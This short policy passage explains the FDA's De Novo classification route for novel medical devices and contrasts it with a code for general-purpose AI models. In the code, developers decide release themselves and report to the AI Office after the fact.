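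US medical device regulation has a route for products with no comparable predecessor. A company can usually sell a moderate-risk device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of device with no equivalent goes into the highest-risk category by default. If its risks are low or moderate, the company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a "De Novo" classification. The company must show that controls such as testing and labelling requirements give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, later devices can use the new one as their comparison.

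Under the Code, too, a new model goes through a full assessment and can then serve as a reference for later ones. But a medical device has a stated purpose, and researchers can often test it on patients who consent and may benefit. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the people it might harm never agreed to a trial. The FDA also decides whether a new device may go on sale. Under the Code, the developer decides whether to release a model, and the AI Office may not receive the full report until 15 business days after release.
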